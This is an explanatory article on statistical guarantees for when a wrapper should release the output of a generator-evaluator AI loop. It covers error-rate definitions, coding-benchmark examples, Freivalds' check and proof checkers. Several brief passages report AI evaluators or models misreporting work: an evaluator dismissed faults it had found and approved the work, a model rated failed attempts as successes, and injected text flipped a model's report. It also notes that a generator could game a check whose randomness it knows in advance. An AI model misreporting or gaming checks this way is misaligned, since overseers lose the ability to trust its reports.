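# Release Guarantees for Black-Box Generator-Evaluator Pipelines

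## What does a release wrapper see, and what does it decide?

A generator-evaluator pipeline is an AI system in which one component proposes an answer and another scores it. The generator is usually a language model. The evaluator, which many papers call a verifier, may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a second language model. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer based on feedback, and the evaluator scores it again. The loop ends by either giving the user an answer or returning nothing. A release wrapper is a layer that makes only this decision and leaves the generator and evaluator unchanged. Evaluators make mistakes, so the hard part is working out what a wrapper can guarantee about the answers it releases.

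### The loop and the release decision

Working systems differ in how they end the loop. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Rethlas, a system for research mathematics in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it. Failed proofs go back with comments, and the loop ends when a proof passes. That proof is still only a "candidate", and a separate agent handles formal verification.

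In a March 2026 post, an engineer at Anthropic described a similar loop for web design, with 5 to 15 rounds per design and an evaluator that clicked through the live page before scoring it. A later version built whole applications. It set a hard threshold for each criterion and sent the work back if it missed any of them. The evaluator was a language model, and in early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. Several rounds of prompt changes improved the evaluator, though some bugs still got through.

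Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind (2026), can also end by reporting that it failed to solve the problem. A release wrapper needs the same option, because the pipeline it wraps cannot solve some tasks.

The notation here follows Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, who treat the ending of the loop as a statistical decision. Call the task $x$. At step $t$ the generator proposes a candidate $C_t$, and the evaluator returns a score $S_t$. Everything visible so far makes up the history:

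$$H_t = (x, C_1, S_1, \dots, C_t, S_t).$$

After each step the wrapper either releases the current candidate or lets the loop continue. The release time $\tau$ is the first step at which it chooses release. The loop can run for at most $T_{\max}$ steps, a limit called the horizon. If $\tau \le T_{\max}$, the user gets $C_\tau$ and $D = 1$. Otherwise the wrapper abstains, the user gets no answer, and $D = 0$. A run is the whole sequence of candidates and scores for one task.

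The decision at step $t$ may use only $H_t$, which makes $\tau$ a stopping time. The wrapper can follow the rule "release at the first score of at least 29 out of 30", but not "release at the step with the highest score of the run", because that would require knowing later scores. It can also release only the current candidate, not an earlier one. This is a drawback because the Anthropic engineer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

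The history does not include the correctness label $Y_t$, which is 1 if candidate $C_t$ is actually correct and 0 if it is not. The user cares about $Y_\tau$, but the wrapper has to work from scores.

### A coding workflow with visible and hidden tests

Cho and Sun's case study illustrates the gap between $S_t$ and $Y_t$ using tasks from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, is a small open-weight model from 2024 that writes ten candidates in sequence for each task. Cho and Sun kept only tasks with at least 100 usable tests, meaning tests that the human-verified solution passes, and selected 100 of those tests per task. Thirty are visible, and the score $S_t$ is the fraction of these that a program passes. The other 70 are hidden and serve as the stronger check, available offline but not when the release decision is made. A program counts as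 correct, $Y_t = 1$, if it passes all 70.

Task 74 illustrates how a wrong program can get a high visible score. The task asks whether a list of words follows the same pattern as a list of letters, so that "red, green, green" matches "a, b, b". The reference solution first checks that the lists have equal length, then that the numbers of distinct words, distinct letters and distinct word-letter pairs are all equal.

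A program that leaves out the length check can still pass a visible test where the lengths differ. One such test compares "red, green, red" with "a, b, c, a, a", and the right answer is "no". The program answers "no" because it counts two distinct words and three distinct letters. But it wrongly answers "yes" for "red, green, green" and "a, b, b, b", because Python's pairing function stops at the end of the shorter list, and the counts of distinct words, letters and pairs are all two. If none of the 30 visible tests is like this second case, the program scores 30 out of 30.

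The generator's real attempts at task 74 came close to this. All ten candidates were wrong, and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Of the 309 wrong candidates that ran without crashing on Cho and Sun's calibration tasks, 24 (about 8%) had perfect visible scores.

A run can also produce a correct program and then return to wrong ones. On task 643, which is to check whether the letter "z" appears in a word other than at its start or end, the first candidate was correct. The next three were wrong, though each passed 29 of 30 visible tests. Steps 5 and 7 were correct again, steps 6 and 8 were wrong, and steps 9 and 10 were correct. A wrapper on this run would have had only scores of 29 and 30 out of 30 to distinguish the correct programs from the wrong ones.

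Larger coding benchmarks show the same gap. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed hidden ones. These figures are not comparable with the 8% above, because they are shares of passing programs and the 8% is a share of wrong programs. Extra rounds of revision do not help with such failures, because a program that passes every visible test gives the feedback loop no failure to correct. In one of the paper's settings, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the feedback loop changed none of them, and five failed the hidden tests.

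The gap is wider when coding agents write the tests themselves. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, found that only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. When an earlier stage had failed, the figure fell to 24.5%.

Hidden tests are a stand-in for correctness. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used coding agents to audit the official test suites of AtCoder, a programming-contest site, and compiled 589 entries recording accepted submissions that were buggy. "Correct" in Cho and Sun's study means "passes 70 more tests", so checking a guarantee against those labels won't catch bugs that the tests miss.

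### Access to the model and access to data

The term "black-box" describes what a wrapper can see of the model, but a wrapper's requirements also include what is known about how past outputs turned out.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, or word fragments). White-box access covers everything, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. For a release wrapper, black-box access also includes the evaluator's scores. These come from a separate component, so the wrapper still receives them when the model provider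 hides token probabilities.

Many users of commercial models cannot get log-probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, lists them among the unsupported parameters. Other providers return them for the most likely tokens, but *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the number of tokens included varies by provider. Without log-probabilities, users have to rely on black-box estimates of uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes these as usually less fine-grained because they are inferred indirectly from the output text.

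Data access has more gradations:

- no labels at all;
- labelled failures, meaning scores earned by outputs known to be wrong;
- labelled examples, meaning single outputs, right and wrong, each with its score and verdict;
- labelled runs, with a verdict on every candidate in a complete sequence;
- feedback that arrives after release, during deployment.

The two kinds of access vary independently. A company that calls a closed model may have thousands of labelled runs, while a researcher with the full weights of an open model may have no labels. The grid below shows what a wrapper can use in each case. Entropy, in the right-hand column, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens; low entropy suggests confidence.

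| Data available | Outputs and scores only | Token probabilities or internals too |
|---|---|---|
| None | The evaluator's score, taken at face value | The model's confidence, also at face value |
| Labelled failures | How the score ranks among scores of known failures (Cho and Sun's wrapper) | How the model's entropy compares with its entropy on known failures |
| Labelled examples | A score threshold set on past outputs | An entropy threshold set on past correct programs (a baseline in Cho and Sun's study) |
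| Labelled runs | How scores and correctness moved together over whole runs (Hegazy and colleagues) | The same, with internal signals added |
| Later feedback | A score threshold that moves as verdicts come in | A confidence threshold that moves as verdicts come in |

The labelled-runs entry refers to *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026), which studies the same kind of loop with the same hidden label $Y_t$. In its protein design application, the evaluator is ESMFold, a fast program for predicting a protein's structure. Labels can be scarce because each one requires running AlphaFold 3, a stronger check that takes more compute. In the coding example, each label requires running 70 more tests.

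Cho and Sun's wrapper is fully black-box, but it still requires labelling. The stronger check must establish in advance which past outputs were failures, and must do so again whenever the generator, the evaluator or the mix of tasks changes.

### Four statistical terms

The **null hypothesis** is the default claim that a statistical test tries to overturn. Cho and Sun's null hypothesis is that the task is infeasible, meaning that the given generator and evaluator cannot produce a reliable solution for it. Nobody can observe this directly, so in the case study they count a task as infeasible if none of its ten candidates passes the hidden tests. The null hypothesis therefore counts as true for 30 of the 178 tasks they held back for the final evaluation, and false for the other 148.

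At each step, Hegazy and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the current candidate is incorrect. On task 643, this hypothesis would be true at step 2 and false at step 5, while Cho and Sun's would be false for the whole run. The choice of null hypothesis affects which error a wrapper can bound.

A **p-value** is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how surprising the evidence would be if the null hypothesis were true. Smaller values mean more surprise. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and likewise for every other cutoff.

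Suppose a new program passes all 30 visible tests. Cho and Sun compare it with a failure pool, a stored set of 170 high scores that wrong programs earned, 24 of them perfect. Counting the new score along with the pool gives

$$p = \frac{1 + 24}{170 + 1} \approx 0.146.$$

A perfect score is therefore only mildly surprising, since known failures have received one before. The 14.6% figure is a valid p-value only if, roughly, new scores on infeasible tasks are no more likely to be high than scores drawn from the pool. It is not the probability that the program is wrong.

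A **calibration set** is a collection of past examples with known correctness, used to set a release threshold. The examples should be separate from the model's training data and typical of future use. Suppose a team has 200 old programs with both visible scores and hidden verdicts. Of the 100 that passed all 30 visible tests, 6 were wrong (6%), and of the 140 that passed at least 28, 21 were wrong (15%). A team that can tolerate 10% wrong among releases picks the threshold of 30. These rates describe the old programs, and a guarantee about new ones needs something to connect the two.

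The usual way to connect old and new cases is to assume they are **exchangeable**, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this assumption. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) explains what follows from it. Suppose there are 19 past scores and one new score, with no ties. If all 20 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of being the highest. We don't need to know anything else about how the scores arise. Ties are common when a score can take only 31 values, but the chance that the new score is strictly higher than all the others is still at most 5%.

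The assumption is easy to break. If the 19 past scores came from first attempts and the new one comes from a tenth attempt, after nine rounds of feedback from the same tests, the 5% figure no longer follows because the new program has had nine extra chances to fit those tests. Hegazy and colleagues assume that whole runs are independent draws from one source, but allow the steps inside a run to depend on each other in any way. Under that assumption, 19 past runs and a new one are exchangeable even though the first and tenth candidates within a run are not, so the chance that the new run's best score beats those of all 19 past runs is again at most 5%.

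## Which error does a release guarantee bound?

A release guarantee limits an error rate, which depends on what the errors are divided by. Suppose a wrapper handles 1,000 tasks, releases answers to 100 of them and gets 50 of those wrong. Wrong releases then make up 5% of all tasks but 50% of releases. The wrapper could therefore meet a guarantee of "at most 5% error" even though half the answers users receive are wrong.

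### Joint risk and release error rate

The **joint risk** is the probability that a task ends with a released answer that is wrong, $P(D = 1, Y_\tau = 0)$. In the example it is 5%. The **release error rate** is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the wrapper released it:

$$R_{\text{out}} = P(Y_\tau = 0 \mid D = 1) = \frac{P(D = 1, Y_\tau = 0)}{P(D = 1)}.$$

In the example, the release error rate is 50%. Limiting this rate to 5% also keeps the joint risk at or below 5%, because the release probability is at most 1. But when releases are rare, limiting the joint risk to 5% may not keep the release error rate below 5%.

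The gap is large in real data. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems within a token limit, then set a threshold that keeps the joint risk at or below 6.5% on average. On 300 test problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, their larger model submitted correct answers to 16.7% of problems and wrong answers to 5.8%. About 26% of the submitted answers were therefore wrong, even though the joint risk was within the target. Their method uses token probabilities, but the arithmetic would be the same for a black-box score.

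*ProbeID* (2026), which helps AI agents check the identity of the software tools they connect to, includes a similar warning. Its theorem bounds the probability that a rule both makes a decision and is wrong. If the rule rarely makes a decision, the error rate among the decisions it does make can be much higher than that bound.

Low release rates also magnify small slack terms in a proof. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that aim for a release error rate of $\alpha$ but leave some slack $\varepsilon$ in the joint probability. Dividing by the release probability gives a bound of $\alpha + \varepsilon / P(D=1)$ on the release error rate. A slack of one percentage point adds 1.25 points to the bound if the wrapper releases 80% of the time, and 20 points if it releases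 5% of the time.

### False releases and false discoveries

The **false-release rate**, $P(D = 1 \mid F = 0)$, is the probability of releasing anything on an infeasible task ($F = 0$). Cho and Sun bound this rate.

The **false discovery rate** applies to a batch of tasks. If the wrapper releases $N$ answers from the batch and $V$ of them are wrong, it is the average over batches of

$$\frac{V}{\max(N, 1)}.$$

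The maximum in the denominator makes the fraction zero when the wrapper releases nothing. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the false discovery rate to errors that come in degrees, and notes that for very large batches the rate approaches the release error rate. For a batch of one task, it equals the joint risk. For batch sizes in between, it can be misleading. If a wrapper releases nothing from nine batches in ten and one wrong answer from the tenth, its false discovery rate is 10% even though every answer it releases is wrong. Online versions of the false discovery rate cover streams of tasks with no fixed end.

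The Stability baseline in Cho and Sun's coding study shows how the rates differ for a single rule. It releases a program when the last two visible scores differ by at most one test and the current score is at least 0.8. On the 178 held-out tasks, it released programs for 7 of the 30 infeasible tasks, and all 7 programs were wrong. It also released programs for 138 of the 148 feasible tasks, and 4 of those programs were wrong.

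| Criterion | Counts for the Stability rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False-release rate | 7 releases on 30 infeasible tasks | 23% |
| Joint risk | 11 wrong releases on 178 tasks | 6.2% |
| Release error rate | 11 wrong releases out of 145 | 7.6% |
| False discovery rate | 11 out of 145 in this one batch | 7.6%, before averaging over batches |

### Guarantees about the calibration set

When a team sets its threshold from labelled examples, its error rate also depends on which examples it happened to collect. Chen and Li's guarantee applies to the average over possible sets of examples. On a second benchmark, DAPO, the same model's wrong submissions came to 7.1% of problems, above the 6.5% target. This does not contradict the guarantee, because some calibration sets and some test sets can give worse results than the average.

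An average error rate can hide large differences between calibration sets. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with no wrong releases, and the other half lead to one with a release error rate of 20%. If both thresholds release equally often, the average is 10%, even though every team gets either 0% or 20%.

A **certificate** with confidence $1-\delta$ is stricter. In the version that Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, uses, $R(\hat\lambda)$ is the release error rate at the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, and the procedure must satisfy

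$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$, at least 90% of calibration sets must lead to a threshold with at most 10% wrong among releases. The 90% describes the procedure, and it counts the times when the procedure finds no acceptable threshold as successes, so a certificate that rarely issues can be valid and still be wrong most of the times it does issue.

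### What makes a task infeasible?

Cho and Sun's guarantee is based on the feasibility state $F$, which is 1 if the pipeline can in principle produce a reliable solution and 0 if it cannot. $F$ depends on both the pipeline and the task. A stronger generator may make an infeasible task feasible, which changes the set of tasks the guarantee covers.

They call the release error rate "the ultimate practical target" but consider it hard to control directly, because the wrapper chooses when to release based on the history and has access only to scores. They also argue that a wrapper should not be penalised for early wrong candidates on feasible tasks. That is fair for candidates the loop goes on to revise, but a released candidate is final. On task 643, where correct and wrong programs alternated, the Stability rule released a wrong program at step 2. The false-release rate does not count this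 error because the task is feasible.

Because $F$ is unobservable, the study substitutes the label "no correct candidate in ten steps", which depends on the horizon. According to Cho and Sun's figures, 126 of the 148 feasible tasks had a correct program at step 1. With a one-step horizon, the other 22 would also have counted as infeasible, raising the infeasible share from 17% to 29%.

The effect is stronger on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave small language models up to 32 independent attempts at command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of TBLite benchmark tasks with one attempt and 85% with 32. If a task were labeled infeasible whenever no candidate was correct, the infeasible share would fall from 58% to 15% without any change to the model.

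The label also depends on chance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, points out that a task an agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. Over ten independent attempts, the chance is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Cho and Sun's candidates come from one sequential run per task, so they may not be independent, but the same task could still get a different label on another run.

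More attempts would not settle which tasks are feasible. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that as attempts accumulate, the share of problems solved at least once never falls and approaches the share with any chance of success. A model that samples its output has some small chance of writing any one of a great many programs. Read literally, "can in principle produce a solution" might therefore make nearly every task feasible, in which case a false-release guarantee would cover almost nothing.

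On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but rated 31 of the 32 as successes when asked to judge them. Few people would call that pipeline reliable, but the task is feasible under the study's label because one candidate was correct. A better definition might set a minimum probability that a run of fixed length contains a correct candidate. Estimating that probability would require several labelled runs per task.

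### From false releases to wrong answers

Cho and Sun's Proposition 1 connects the false-release rate to the release error rate. It needs three more quantities:

- $\pi_0 = P(F = 0)$, the share of tasks that are infeasible;
- $\beta = P(D = 1 \mid F = 1)$, the release probability on feasible tasks;
- $q = P(Y_\tau = 0 \mid D = 1, F = 1)$, the error rate among releases on feasible tasks.

Let $w = P(F = 0 \mid D = 1)$ be the share of releases that come from infeasible tasks. In the worst case all of those are wrong. Of the remaining releases, a fraction $q$ are wrong, so

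$$R_{\text{out}} \le w + (1 - w)q = q + (1 - q)w.$$

Bayes' rule gives $w$ in terms of the actual false-release rate $a$:

$$w = \frac{a\,\pi_0}{a\,\pi_0 + \beta\,(1 - \pi_0)}.$$

This fraction grows with $a$. The wrapper guarantees $a \le \alpha$, so putting $\alpha$ in place of $a$ gives the largest possible share, $w_{\max}$, and with it the bound:

$$w_{\max} = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_0}{\alpha\,\pi_0 + \beta\,(1 - \pi_0)}, \qquad R_{\text{out}} \le q + (1 - q)\,w_{\max}.$$

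At $\alpha = 0.10$, Cho and Sun's wrapper released on 77% of the feasible tasks and made no errors on them, so we can set $\beta = 0.77$ and $q = 0$. If 17% of tasks are infeasible, as in their study, then out of 1,000 tasks the guarantee allows up to 17 releases on the 170 infeasible ones. The 830 feasible tasks produce about 639 correct releases. The bound on the share of releases that are wrong is therefore $17/656$, or about 2.6%.

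If 80% of tasks are infeasible and nothing else changes, the guarantee allows 80 wrong releases, and the 200 feasible tasks produce 154 correct ones. The bound rises to $80/234$, or about 34%, even though the false-release guarantee is still 10%. Similarly, if a medical test has a fixed false-positive rate, a larger share of its positive results are false when the disease is rarer. Lowering the bound to 5% with this mix of tasks would require an $\alpha$ of about 1%, and a stricter $\alpha$ usually lowers $\beta$ as well.

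The bound can never be lower than $q$, and the false-release guarantee doesn't limit $q$. Cho and Sun attribute $q$ to the quality of the generator, but the stopping rule also matters because it determines which candidate is released. Their estimate of zero for $q$ comes from 114 releases. If those releases are independent, a true error rate of up to 2.6% is compatible with seeing no errors, at 95% confidence. Setting $q$ to 2.6% roughly doubles the first bound, to about 5%. To use the proposition, a team therefore needs labelled results from feasible tasks and a good estimate of its own task mix, as well as the guarantee.

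### Users, operators and auditors

A user who has just received an answer wants to know the release error rate. The joint risk also counts tasks on which the wrapper released no answer, and the user already knows that theirs was not one of them. The false-release rate is even less directly useful, because the user doesn't know whether the task was feasible. The release error rate is still an average over tasks, so the chance of error may be higher for an unusually hard question.

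Which error an operator cares about depends on who pays for mistakes. If each wrong release costs a fixed amount to correct, the joint risk is the natural choice, because a 5% limit means that at most 50 wrong releases are expected per 1,000 tasks. Bai and Jin recommend it when there is a fixed budget for errors, and prefer an error rate per release when only low-risk cases should be released.

Contracts may require the latter. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hypothetical hospital whose contract caps the answers that fail a rule-based check at 5% of all released answers. A joint-risk guarantee of 5% would not keep this hospital within its contract, because the wrapper from the opening example satisfies such a guarantee. The contract also applies to this hospital's own stream of answers at every moment, so a low average over many hospitals would not be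 enough either. No wrapper can guarantee a rate of at most 5% at every moment unless its early releases never fail the check, because a failure on the first release makes the rate 100%. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee therefore allows a margin above 5% that shrinks as releases accumulate.

An auditor examines one system with one threshold in place. An average over calibration sets that the operator might have collected gives little information about that threshold, so a certificate with confidence $1-\delta$ is more useful. The false-release rate also has some appeal, because the auditor can test it on a set of tasks that the pipeline fails without knowing how common such tasks are among the operator's customers. But the auditor does need the task mix to predict how often customers will get wrong answers. For the Stability rule, changing the infeasible share from 17% to 80% would raise the release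 error rate from 7.6% to about 51%, if the rule's behaviour on each kind of task stayed the same.

### Why always abstaining passes

A wrapper that never releases anything has a false-release rate and a joint risk of zero. Its false discovery rate is also zero because of the maximum in the denominator. It also satisfies the certificate, because Balaji sets the error rate to zero when the procedure abstains on everything. Only the release error rate has no value, because there are no releases to divide by, and Wang and colleagues leave it undefined.

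A guarantee therefore needs a release rate beside it. Cho and Sun report $\beta$, which is zero for a wrapper that always abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two sides in one score:

$$\text{utility} = \text{release rate} \times (1 - \text{release error rate} - c),$$

where $c$ is the share of released answers that must be correct for releasing to be worthwhile. Always abstaining scores zero. With $c = 0.6$, the wrapper that releases 10% of its outputs and gets half of them wrong scores $0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.6) = -0.01$, slightly worse than releasing nothing.

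## What can be guaranteed without any labelled data?

Without labels, a wrapper cannot connect the evaluator's scores to correctness. If the evaluator's error patterns are also unknown, the wrapper can limit wrong releases only by limiting releases overall. Some evaluators are exceptions because there is a proven bound on how often they can pass a wrong answer. Other methods guarantee a property other than correctness, such as that an answer is the one the model gives most often.

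### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose a company uses one language model to answer staff questions about its travel policy and a second model to score the answers. Of 1,000 answers, 800 get top marks, and the wrapper releases those. In one scenario, the policy the models learned from is still in force, and all 800 answers are right. In another, the company has replaced the policy, and all 800 are wrong. The questions, answers and scores are identical in both scenarios, so any rule that uses only them will release the same answers either way.

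The same construction works against every rule that uses no labels and assumes nothing about the evaluator. For any such rule, there is a possible world in which the record looks the same but every release is wrong. A guarantee has to hold in that world too, so a rule can guarantee a joint risk of at most 5% only by releasing on at most 5% of tasks. No such rule that ever releases can guarantee a release error rate below 100%. Collecting more unlabelled scores doesn't help, because both worlds would produce the same scores.

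Mathematics and code need more care, because the task and the candidate determine whether the candidate is correct. The program for task 74 that omits the length check is wrong in any world, but a wrapper that uses only scores treats its perfect score the same as a correct program's. A wrapper that analyzes the program and detects that it fails on lists of unequal length has in effect added a second evaluator, and someone must then show that this evaluator is reliable.

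### How far apart must the scores be?

The two worlds above are an extreme case. Usually the scores on feasible and infeasible tasks differ somewhat, and Cho and Sun show how much a rule can gain from the difference. They measure it by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Write $P_1$ and $P_0$ for the distributions of what the wrapper sees on feasible and infeasible tasks. Every release rule satisfies

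$$P(D = 1 \mid F = 1) \le P(D = 1 \mid F = 0) + \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0).$$

The proof takes one step. Whether the wrapper releases depends only on the information available to it, so the probabilities of release under $P_1$ and $P_0$ can differ by at most the largest gap between $P_1$ and $P_0$ over all events.

If the false-release rate is 0.10 and the distance is 0.30, the wrapper can release on at most 40% of feasible tasks and must abstain on the rest. Releasing on 77% of them at the same false-release rate would require a distance of at least 0.67.

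A rule can reach the 40% in a favourable case. Suppose 30% of feasible runs get scores that infeasible runs never get, 30% of infeasible runs get scores that feasible runs never get, and the remaining 70% of each group cannot be told apart by score. The best rule releases all the feasible runs with unique scores and a random seventh of the runs that cannot be told apart, so it releases 40% of feasible runs and 10% of infeasible ones.

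In other cases the bound is loose. If a perfect score occurs on 50% of feasible tasks and 20% of infeasible ones, and the wrapper sees only whether the score is perfect, the distance is again 0.30. To reduce the false-release rate to 10%, the wrapper must ignore half of the perfect scores, and it then releases on only 25% of feasible tasks.

Cho and Sun state the result for the full history, which includes the task itself. Read literally, this can make the bound uninformative, because whether a task is feasible depends only on the pipeline and the task. No task is in both the feasible and infeasible groups, so the distance between the two distributions of histories is 1. The bound becomes informative for a rule that uses only part of the history, such as the scores, because the same proof works with the distributions of the scores alone.

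The Stability baseline in the coding study is such a rule. It released on 93% of feasible tasks and 23% of infeasible ones, so the two score distributions were probably at least about 0.70 apart. This estimate is rough because there were only 30 infeasible tasks.

That estimate required the hidden tests. Even when the scores differ, you can't tell from an unlabelled record which scores go with correct answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example with two Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.6 answered questions and defended its answers, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 challenged them and then accepted or rejected them. The rates below count acceptances in which Sonnet never changed its answer.

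| Question set | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 67% | 15% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (513 harder questions) | 25% | 32% | 31% |

Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right on the first set, but not on the second, where it may even have been slight evidence that the answer was wrong. A team without labels would see only the last column, so it would know that Haiku had become stricter but not that its acceptance was no longer evidence of a right answer.

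### A check with a known false-pass rate

The two-worlds argument fails if one of the worlds is impossible. Suppose a wrong answer passes the evaluator at most 1% of the time, no matter how the generator produced it. If 80% of answers pass, they can't all be wrong. This conclusion requires a proof of the 1% bound, but no labels.

Rusins Freivalds published a check of this kind in 1977. Someone supplies a matrix $C$ and claims that it is the product of two $d \times d$ matrices $A$ and $B$. Multiplying $A$ and $B$ again by the usual method takes about $d^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' check instead works as follows:

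1. Draw a random vector $r$ of length $d$, each entry 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute $Br$, then $A(Br)$, and separately $Cr$.
3. Pass if $A(Br) = Cr$, and fail otherwise.

The check needs three matrix-vector products, or about $3d^2$ multiplications. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let $\Delta = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, some entry $\Delta_{ij}$ is not zero. The check passes only if $\Delta r = 0$, so entry $i$ of $\Delta r$ must be zero. Fix every entry of $r$ except $r_j$. Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes entry $i$ of $\Delta r$ by $\Delta_{ij}$, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. Since the two values are equally likely, the chance of passing is at most 1/2.

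Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The candidate $C$ has one wrong entry, a 9 that should be 8. With $r = (1, 1)$, $A(Br) = (8, 18)$ but $Cr = (8, 19)$, so $C$ fails the check. With $r = (1, 0)$, both products are $(4, 10)$, so $C$ passes. Two of the four possible vectors catch the error.

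Each further round with a new random vector at least halves the chance of a false pass, so a wrong product passes all $k$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Ten rounds bring this below one in a thousand. For matrices with a thousand rows, ten rounds take about 3% of the arithmetic of a full multiplication.

The bound holds whether $C$ came from a language model, a faulty chip or someone trying to cheat, because the only randomness in the proof is in $r$. But the check must draw $r$ after the generator has committed to $C$. If the generator had access to $r = (1, 0)$ beforehand, it could fill the second column of $C$ with arbitrary values and still pass.

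Computer scientists call this approach program checking. The check applies to one output at a time, so nobody has to prove anything about the program that produced it.

Software tests lack the property that makes Freivalds' check work, which is that any error in a matrix product, however small, shows up for at least half of the possible vectors. An error in a program may show up on only one input in a million. Even a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 70 random tests with probability $0.99^{70}$, or about 49%. Random tests can therefore bound how often a program is wrong on inputs like the test inputs, but not the chance that it contains an error.

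### The cost of many attempts

A loop gives a generator several chances to pass. If it makes up to $N$ attempts and each gets $k$ fresh rounds, the probability that any wrong product passes is at most $N \cdot 2^{-k}$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. To keep the total at or below $\delta$, the check needs at least $\log_2(N/\delta)$ rounds per attempt. For $\delta = 0.001$:

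| Maximum attempts | Rounds per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 |

Allowing a thousand times as many attempts requires ten more rounds per attempt. The extra work is smaller than the table suggests, because the check can stop at the first failed round, and a wrong product takes at most two rounds on average to fail. The number of attempts doesn't need a limit. If the error probability for attempt $n$ is capped at $\delta / (n(n+1))$, the caps add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many attempts.

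The check has to draw new random vectors each time it runs. If it reused the same ten vectors and reported what went wrong, the generator could learn the vectors and build a wrong matrix that passes all ten. The visible tests in the coding workflow have this weakness because they stay the same through all ten steps.

In the terms of the previous section, $\delta$ bounds the joint risk. It also bounds the false-release rate, because every candidate on a task the generator can't solve is wrong. It doesn't bound the release error rate, which depends on how often the generator is right.

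Suppose a poor generator makes one attempt at each of a million products and gets 1,000 of them right. With ten rounds, up to 976 of the 999,000 wrong products could pass, so nearly half of the released products could be wrong. Ten more rounds reduce the expected number of wrong releases to at most one. A team therefore still needs a lower estimate of the generator's success rate, but it can be very rough because each extra round halves the bound on expected wrong releases.

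### What proof checkers leave open

A proof checker such as Lean is an evaluator whose false-pass bound is zero, provided the checker has no bugs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so the bound stays at zero however many proofs a generator submits. Some other formal tools have the same property. For example, when a solver reports that a logical formula can be satisfied, it can supply values for the variables, and a short program can check them by substitution.

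This certainty covers only the formal statement. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides an LLM-solver system into three steps. A language model translates the user's question into logic, a solver decides the resulting formula, and a language model reports the result in ordinary words. Only the solver's decision has a certificate that someone can check independently.

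The translation is the hardest part to guarantee. Suppose someone specifies task 74 as "answer yes exactly when the numbers of distinct words, distinct letters and distinct pairs are equal", and forgets to require lists of equal length. The program without the length check meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. Whether the user wanted this specification is a fact about the user, and the two-worlds argument fully applies to it.

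Translation errors are common enough to matter. Huang and Deng cite an early study in which a strong model translated only 38 of 150 mathematical statements perfectly. Models have improved a great deal since, but the survey also covers work in which rewording a statement without changing its meaning changed the meaning of its formal version. In another benchmark, models often wrote correct code with an unfaithful specification.

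Releasing only what passes can also concentrate these errors. Suppose 5% of formal statements are accidentally so weak that the generator always proves them, while it can prove only 20% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, the wrapper releases 50 proofs of the wrong statement and 190 of the right one, so the error rate rises from 5% of statements to 21% of releases.

The reporting step is easier to fix. Huang and Deng found that misleading text in a model's input can make it report the opposite of a verified result. They fix this by having ordinary code compute the yes-or-no answer from the solver's verdict, so the model's wording can't change it.

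### Checks that people carry out

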